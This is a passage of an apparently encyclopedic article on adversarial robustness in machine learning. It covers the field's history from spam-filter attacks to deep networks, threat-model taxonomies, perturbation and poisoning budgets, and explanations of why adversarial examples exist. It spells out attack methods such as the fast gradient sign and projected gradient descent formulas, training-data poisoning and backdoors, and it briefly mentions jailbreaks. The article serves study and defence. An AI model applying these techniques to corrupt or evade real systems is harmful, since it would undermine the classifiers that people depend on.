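# Adversarial robustness in machine learning and its relation to training-time security

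## What adversarial robustness means and where the field came from

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. It is part of a wider field, adversarial machine learning, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds a finished system inputs altered so that it gets them wrong, which are called adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the system learns, so that it is faulty before anyone uses it. Researchers demonstrated both attacks on spam filters and other security software years before deep neural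 networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, made the subject widely known.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs into "stop", "speed limit" and "give way". A computer stores a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high as a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier turns these numbers into a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. The probabilities depend on the classifier's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the function. A large network has millions or billions of parameters, too many to choose by hand.

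Training sets the classifier's parameters. It needs a training set, here photographs that each have a correct label y, and a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If it gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. The gradient can also be calculated for the input, with the parameters held fixed. It then shows how the loss responds to each pixel, which many evasion attacks use.

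At test time the parameters stay fixed and the classifier labels photographs that were not in the training set. The usual reason to expect good performance on them is an assumption that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. If that holds, a low training loss is a reasonable guide to later performance, provided that the model has not simply memorised its examples. A lookup table, for instance, would have zero training loss but be useless on anything new. Attacks break this assumption by changing either the data that arrive at test time (evasion) or the training data (poisoning).

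Training and test time are less clearly separated in systems that keep learning. An organisation may retrain its spam filter every week on the mail it has received, so this week's test inputs become next week's training data. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that this adaptability helps a poisoner, who can shift the filter gradually and may be hard to notice.

### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

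The ordinary risk of a classifier is its average loss on unaltered data:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here E is the average over pairs of inputs and correct labels drawn from the distribution the classifier will face. Researchers can't average over every possible input, so they estimate the risk on a test set kept out of training. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and one minus the risk is the clean accuracy.

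Adversarial risk puts an attacker inside the average:

R_adv(f) = E[max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

The symbol δ is a change to the input, here a number added to each of the 3,072 values in the photograph. "Allowed" means within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the threat model (the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do) permits. The attacker picks the worst allowed change for each photograph separately, before the formula averages over photographs. The formula also keeps the label y unchanged, which makes sense only if no allowed change really turns a stop sign into something else. This is one reason budgets tend to be small.

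Adversarial risk can never be lower than ordinary risk, because the attacker is always allowed to change nothing, and it can be much higher. Suppose the road-sign classifier gets 95 of 100 test photographs right, but for 40 of those 95, some change within the budget would make it answer wrongly. Measured as the fraction of errors, its ordinary risk is 0.05 and its adversarial risk is 0.45. Its clean accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy against an attacker who always finds the worst change is 55%. A real attack may miss some of the 40, and the measured robust accuracy will then be too high.

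Poisoning needs a different formula because adversarial risk treats the classifier f as fixed. If f_S is the classifier trained on the set S, a poisoner replaces S with a corrupted set S′, and the damage is measured by the expected loss E[loss(f_S′(x), y)] on unmodified test inputs x. This measure suits an attacker who wants general failure, while one who cares about a few particular inputs would measure success on those instead.

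### Deliberate attack, random noise and changing data

A classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack. Noise from a cheap camera amounts to drawing δ at random, so its effect is measured by the average loss over the draws, whereas adversarial risk uses the maximum loss over all allowed δ. If one allowed change in a million causes the classifier to misclassify a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign, camera noise will almost never produce that change, but an attacker who can search for it needs to find it only once.

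Data also shift without an attacker, as when a country redesigns its signs or a camera maker changes its lenses. Methods for tracking such drift do not solve the adversarial problem because, as *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explained, they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. Spam did change in response to filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history and survey of the field, recounts that spammers began in 2005 to put their messages inside attached images to evade text filters. Filter makers responded with software that read the text in the images, and spammers then added random patterns to the images to defeat the software.

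Later definitions keep this distinction. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that arise without an adversary, such as inaccuracy caused by design flaws. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, treat robustness to natural shifts as a related but separate problem. The separation matters because, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural shifts need not fit. For example, a guarantee for small changes to each pixel may not cover snow on a sign.

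### Spam filters and worms, 2004 to 2010

Spam filtering gave researchers a real adversary to study. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented an attack, "Bayes vs. Bayes", that trained one statistical filter on another's responses to find words that would get spam past the second filter. The same year, Dalvi and colleagues published a formal treatment that described classification as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through, but each alteration reduces that gain because a message changed too much no longer sells anything.

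Their experiments used naive Bayes, a simple method that was then standard for spam filtering. It adds up the evidence from individual words as if the words were independent. One test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message ten times the penalty for letting spam through, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while a filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

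This recovery depends on strong assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the improved filter modeled exactly the strategy the simulated spammer used. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds in the word-adding setting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Retraining made the words the spammer had used look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, and they then began to look innocent again. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They studied how an attacker could instead learn enough about a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted features, to evade it.

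Attacks on training followed almost at once. In 2006, *Paragraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, examined how an attacker could mislead programs that learn to recognise internet worms from a pool of harmless samples and a pool of malicious ones. Whoever writes the worm can influence what the malicious pool contains.

Barreno and colleagues put the two lines of work into one scheme that same year. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. They asked whether an attacker could find intrusions that the detector would miss, and whether an attacker could "mis-train" it. They called attacks on training "causative" and the rest "exploratory", and sorted each kind further by the attacker's aims.

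Barreno and colleagues also analysed one poisoning attack mathematically, against a deliberately naive detector that accepts anything inside a ball of fixed radius around the average of its training data, then retrains on what it accepts. If the detector starts with N honest data points and the attacker controls all later data, moving the ball a distance of D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) malicious points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 for one radius and about 19,000 for three. This exponential growth favours the defender, but the result applies only to this toy detector. They described their suggested defences as speculative.

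Barreno and colleagues describe a 1993 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li as the first theoretical work they knew of on learning in the presence of an adversary. Kearns and Li showed that a learner that must keep its error rate below some level e can in general tolerate malicious training data only if it makes up less than e/(1 + e) of the total, which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%. This is an upper limit on what any learner can be guaranteed to tolerate, and a particular learner may tolerate less.

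In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. They sent mail that the filter would later train on as spam, so that it would learn to block legitimate messages. With 101 attack messages added to a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. A more focused version, for an attacker who knew a good deal about one expected message, kept that message out of the inbox 90% of the time. Nelson and colleagues explicitly distinguished their attack, which changed the filter itself, from earlier ones that changed spam to get past it.

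The 1% figure makes the attack look a little more impressive than it was, because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues reported that when these made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. There was also little sign that spammers used the attack. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) remarked that a 2004 technical report had described something very similar and that he had not seen spammers doing it.

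By the end of the decade the subject had its own meetings, including a 2007 workshop at NIPS (a leading machine learning conference) and a recurring workshop on AI and security. It also had a survey, *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which used SpamBayes to illustrate its classification of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues), which grew out of a 2010 talk, used the name the field has kept and still called the field "emerging".

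### From security software to deep networks

SpamBayes scores words one at a time, which left open whether more sophisticated learners would be harder to corrupt. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin and were among the most popular learning methods of the day. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data. They conceded that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but the assumption gives a worst-case analysis, and a real attacker could use similar data instead.

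Early evasion attacks had beaten linear classifiers, and some researchers thought that nonlinear ones, whose decision boundaries can curve, might resist. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They said they had no rigorous explanation for this. Biggio and Roli later attributed the result to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one.

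Later in 2013, Biggio and other colleagues tried an attack designed for nonlinear models. It used the gradient to find which changes to an input would most affect the model's output, and it succeeded against nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks, including on images of handwritten digits. It also worked when the attacker had only a substitute model trained on similar data. Šrndić and Laskov then used the method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. They had earlier mistaken the weakness of an attack for the strength of a model, as later researchers would many times.

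Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who were not working on security, discovered adversarial examples independently and reported them in a paper that circulated in 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned about images, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's output. They expected the background or the shape of an object to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible.

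This result drew computer vision researchers into the field, and most of them worked on test-time attacks. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. They complain that many recent authors date the field from 2014, and that some rediscovered older ideas, such as attacking through a substitute model. Biggio has an interest in an earlier date because he co-wrote several of the earlier papers, but the publication dates support him, and Tekeste and colleagues also call the 2014 starting point a misconception.

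Work on poisoning continued but received less attention. In 2018 Biggio and Roli could still describe attempts to poison deep networks as preliminary. The computation required was probably part of the reason. Someone studying evasion can keep one trained network and alter the inputs, while the gradient-based poisoning methods of the time required retraining the model repeatedly as the corrupted data changed.

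## Threat models for inputs and for training data

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the claim of robustness false. The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 adds the stage at which the attack happens to the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

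### The four dimensions of the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks during training from attacks on the deployed model. They also distinguish three goals an attacker may have: making the system useless to everyone (an availability breakdown), making it give particular wrong answers (an integrity violation), or extracting private information about the model or its training data. Privacy attacks need not cause errors, so measures of robustness do not cover them.

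They also list six capabilities. Five cover what an attacker may control or access: training data, test data, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code, and queries to the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of the corrupted examples. The last dimension, the attacker's knowledge, ranges from everything about the system to almost nothing.

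| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Test inputs, sometimes with query access | Anything from the whole model to its answers only |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Availability | Part of the training data, with or without its labels | Varies from full to minimal |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Integrity, on a few chosen inputs | Part of the training data, usually without its labels | The chosen inputs; knowledge of the model varies |
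| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Integrity, on inputs with the trigger | Part of the training data and the test inputs; sometimes the source code or the model instead of the data | The trigger; knowledge of the model varies |
| Model poisoning | Training, or supply of a model | Availability or integrity | The parameters, or updates to them | Usually the parameters, at least in part |

In model poisoning, an attacker changes the model directly rather than through its training data. This is mostly a concern in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. A dishonest participant can send a harmful update. A supplier could also tamper with a model before delivering it.

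Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker has to teach the model the trigger during training and then put it into an input at test time. This applies to backdoors planted through data, but they also note that an attacker who controls the source code can plant one, particularly when the victim has outsourced the training, and that a model poisoner can plant one through the parameters. In each case, someone still has to present the trigger at test time.

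The word "targeted" causes confusion because it has different meanings in work on evasion and on poisoning. In evasion, it usually means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In poisoning, it means that the attacker chooses which inputs the model will get wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the survey on which NIST based its classification of poisoning, avoids the problem by recording the two choices separately.

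Other schemes besides NIST's are in use. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) organises attacks by the life cycle of a model and puts attacks on its weights (parameters) in a separate class. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions) because both use data to act on a model. That grouping is less useful for studying robustness because it combines attacks that change the model with attacks that leave it unchanged.

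### Budgets for inputs

To set a perturbation budget, researchers need a way to measure the size of a change. If δ is the list of changes to an input's d numbers, the two most common measures are:

- **ℓ∞ distance:** ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single number.
- **ℓ2 distance:** ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one.

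A third measure, ℓ0, counts how many numbers changed. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still lists these three as the common constraints.

The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change each value by at most 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers normally rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write the budget as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. With up to 17 options for each value, one photograph has up to 17^3072 allowed versions, or about 10^3,780, which is too many to try one by one, so attackers have to search for one that works.

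An ℓ2 budget allows some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids and forbids some that it allows. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 1.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each of the 3,072 values by just under 7 steps, slightly less than the ℓ∞ budget allows. The attacker could instead change only two values, each from 0 to 255, for an ℓ2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. The ℓ∞ budget forbids that change. Moving every value by the full 8 steps is within the ℓ∞ budget, but it gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which is over the ℓ2 budget.

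Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers who attack a defence to stay within the budget its designers stated. If the designers claimed robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack using ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 may show that the defence has limited practical value, but it does not refute the claim. Such an attack could change a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, which is outside the stated budget.

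### Budgets for training data

A poisoner's budget takes more than one number to describe. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, who compute guarantees against poisoning, write it out in full. In their bounded model the attacker may modify up to n of the N training examples, and each modified example must satisfy

‖x − x̃‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖y − ỹ‖_q ≤ ν

Here x̃ and ỹ are the altered input and label, and p and q specify which distance is used. Setting ν to zero leaves the labels unchanged, as in clean-label poisoning. Setting ε to zero gives label flipping, in which the attacker changes only labels. Sosnin and colleagues also define an unbounded model, in which the attacker may replace up to n examples with anything.

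The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so a 1% poisoning budget lets an attacker change 500 of them. If the changes are bounded at 8/255, a person checking those 500 images would probably notice nothing, but without a bound the attacker could replace them with random noise or unrelated photographs. A report of "1% poisoning" is therefore incomplete unless it also states whether the changes are bounded, and by how much.

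It also matters whether the attacker inserts examples or modifies existing ones. Adding 500 images to a set of 50,000 leaves every clean image in place, while modifying 500 removes 500 of them. The difference is trivial at 1% but grows with the attacker's budget. An attacker who inserts 50,000 images controls half of the enlarged set, but one who modifies 50,000 controls the whole set. The share of examples can also be misleading when examples vary in length, as in the SpamBayes attack, which used very long messages.

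Insertion is often the easier of the two for an outsider. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list all used insertion against systems that kept learning after release. Users fed offensive material to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, so that it would misclassify the family.

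An attacker who can add training data does not always control its labels. For example, a malware author can submit files to a shared security service, but antivirus software or another outside process labels them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore regard clean-label poisoning as a realistic threat model.

Researchers have often studied attacks that alter a large share of the training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) reviewed the papers that Cinà and colleagues had surveyed. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered between 10% and 30%, and in the other 12 they altered less.

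Grosse and colleagues then surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were publicly accessible. For 4.7%, outsiders could access both the training data and test inputs, as a backdoor attack requires. These figures understate the exposure, because an attacker can tamper with public data before a company collects them. Among respondents whose training data were closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three quarters of the data from public sources. Most respondents used either a lot of public data or none, so the middle range, which researchers had studied most, was the least common in practice. The survey dates from 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to language models, which developers train on large amounts of web text.

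### Why the two budgets have no common scale

A limit of ε = 8/255 on input perturbations, about 3% of the full range of a pixel value, cannot be compared in size with a limit of 1% of the training set. The first is a distance between two versions of one input, while the second is a count of examples and does not specify how far each one can move. Sosnin and colleagues therefore need both n, the number of examples changed, and ε, the distance each can move, in their bounded model.

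An evasion attacker also gets a fresh ε for every test input, and the model's outputs on unaltered inputs stay the same. A poisoner uses its budget once, before training, and the damage can then reach test inputs that nobody has altered. How much damage a poisoner does by corrupting a given share of the training data depends on which examples it corrupts, the rest of the data and the learning algorithm's response (a later section explains how poisoning changes a model). When a poisoning budget includes an ε, it limits changes to training images, not to test images. A backdoor attacker corrupts a share of the training data and also adds a trigger to the test input, so a claim of robustness to backdoors has to state the budget for each.

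Researchers can compare attacks by the harm they do to the same model or by their cost. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue for threat models based on cost, since attackers generally take the cheapest route. This is hard at present because few papers report costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, but this can be a poor measure of cost. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

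### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the network is built) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Researchers have not used these terms consistently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted this inconsistency and proposed that any convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

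A poisoner acts before the model is trained, so white-box knowledge means knowing how the victim will train it. Sosnin and colleagues include in this the data, the architecture, the initial parameters and the training settings. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoners train a substitute model on similar data, design the attack against that model, and rely on the attack transferring to the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues also point out that some poisoning attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance exactly which test inputs the model should get wrong, an assumption that earlier papers had left unstated.

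Few outsiders have white-box access. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its test inputs, while 34.6% gave them access to the test inputs, with or without the model. Defenders nevertheless test against white-box attackers.

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if the defender can replace them when they leak and an attacker cannot work them out from queries. A defense that draws new random numbers for each input meets these conditions, but one that adds the same random vector to every output does not, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

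An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget therefore also withstands every black-box attack within that budget, but the reverse does not hold. Attackers also sometimes obtain the model. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) assumed an attacker who had the code and parameters of a licence-plate reader, which is plausible when the reader is open-source.

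Researchers still disagree about whether weaker attackers are worth studying. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The two positions suit different purposes. A company that wants to reduce fraud this year may benefit from a defence that a well-informed attacker could beat, provided it does not describe the defence as robust. A researcher who claims that a method makes models robust needs to test it against well-informed attackers.

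### Do small distances describe real attackers?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defence addressed a threat that no real attacker posed. Those papers assumed that the attacker was given a random image from the test set and could make only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need a change that people could not notice, and found no compelling case.

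They described five sets of rules, from the most restrictive to the least:

- **Indistinguishable change:** people cannot tell the altered input from the original.
- **Preserved content:** any change is allowed if the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, since the viewers are on the attacker's side.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker can build any input that looks real to a person, such as a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
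- **Required content:** the input must do a job. Spam has to advertise something and malware has to run.
- **No constraint:** a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

The altered stop sign, researchers' favourite example, is unconvincing under this analysis, because an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also argued that ℓp distances (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it produces a large distance. Two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

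Gilmer and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment on the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken this defence within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When the researchers ignored the budget and changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

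Evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers mostly evade models without computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain, and the evasive ones relied on simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else in the second half of 2020. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients, and a successful gradient-based attack might also go unnoticed.

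Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-distance threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but they argue that robustness to small changes is almost certainly necessary, though not sufficient. An attacker who can make any change that preserves an image's content can also make tiny changes, so a model that fails on tiny changes is not robust to that attacker. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to popularise the small-distance model, co-wrote both their guide and the 2018 criticism.

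This argument holds when the attacker can set each pixel directly. It is weaker elsewhere, because a small change to a list of numbers may not correspond to anything the attacker can do. A malicious program has to keep working after the change, and a sticker on a road sign has to work in different light and from different angles. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the features measured by network intrusion detectors are tightly linked, and that outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor easily query it. For such a detector, failure under a small ℓ∞ change may be weak evidence about its security.

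Small distances also make a workable test problem. Within a small enough distance the correct label stays the same, so researchers can score millions of altered images without asking people to relabel them. They can also set an exact limit on the changes and compare defences under it. Gilmer and colleagues note that Goodfellow and two co-authors originally meant this as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 they had not. The best defences had essentially been trained on the test measure and did not generalise to other threat models. Even for this toy problem, computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) still warned in *Position* that guarantees for ℓp distances are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images.

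Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this should count as a loss of security, because an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagrees. He holds that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that the right choice of model depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

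## How adversarial examples are found and why they exist

To find an adversarial example, an attacker searches for the change within the budget that most increases the loss. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can do this by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Researchers have had simple, effective methods for attacking deep networks this way since 2014, but they still disagree about why such small changes work.

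### Following the gradient

A linear classifier shows how small changes add up. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of a photograph's 3,072 values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "stop" if the total score is above zero. With ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers the score most by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative weight. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts go the same way:

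ε‖w‖₁ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the score would typically move by ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The deliberate change moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size. The gap is wider in larger images, because the effect of the deliberate change grows with the number of values, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

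Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the same idea to neural networks and called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε makes success more likely but the change easier to see. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

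For a linear classifier, this single step gives the worst allowed change. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the end of a full-sized step. Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

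Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel value started at 100 and the budget allows 92 to 108, a step that takes it to 110 ends at 108. Attackers often run the search from several starting points and keep the best result. For an ℓ2 budget, they usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change if it is too long. To obtain a particular wrong label, they lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

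### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even when the second network has a different design or was trained on a different sample of data. This is called transfer, and attacks that use a substitute model depend on it.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often adversarial examples made for one network also fool another of the same design, trained separately on CIFAR-10. Images altered by projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 made the first network give a chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time and made the second give that same label 52.1% of the time. If the networks' errors were unrelated, the second result should almost never occur, so an explanation of adversarial examples also has to account for what different networks have in common.

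### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Many small pixel changes can then add up, as they do in the linear example.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the space of possible images into regions and apply one linear formula within each. The paper found that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version passed through many regions, and that the fast gradient sign method tended to choose directions that crossed more regions than random directions did. It concluded that the linear explanation was false. That conclusion is a little too strong, because neighbouring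 regions can have similar formulas, so a network could stay roughly linear across many of them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises a different objection, that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity therefore better explains why one gradient step is often enough to produce an adversarial example than why the vulnerability exists.

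### High-dimensional geometry

Another explanation is that in a high-dimensional space, almost all the points in a shape can lie close to any surface that cuts the shape into two large parts. This effect is called concentration of measure. For example, suppose images have 3,072 values, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and are classed as "bright" if their average value is above one half and "dark" otherwise. Two random images are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance, yet about 95% of all images are within 0.57 of the surface dividing the classes. Crossing that surface changes an image's true class, so the example illustrates the crowding but not an error by a classifier.

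In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) turned this effect into a theorem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, in high dimensions, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the inputs are spread over the unit hypercube (the set of all images with values from 0 to 1) and the probability density of each class stays below a fixed bound. This bound prevents a class from being packed into a tiny part of the cube.

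Photographs may not meet these conditions. An image drawn at random from the cube looks like television static, and real photographs occupy a very small part of the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also describes a later proof that adversarial examples are not inevitable when the data are sufficiently localised. Human vision is another difficulty for the argument. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) notes that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low but nonzero error rate.

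Experiments also show that training can prevent much of the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and found a robust accuracy of 0.0% for an ordinary network and 70.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. Geometry may set some limit on robustness, but ordinary networks fall well short of it.

A robust classifier could exist and still be hard to learn. Ilyas and colleagues describe a theoretical model, by Ludwig Schmidt and others, in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one requires a number of examples that grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues proposed that the obstacle could be computation rather than the amount of data. In their artificial tasks, each input contains a faint signal that reveals its label. A classifier can use this signal to be perfectly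 accurate, but an attacker can easily erase or reverse it.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns in ordinary photographs that really do predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse.

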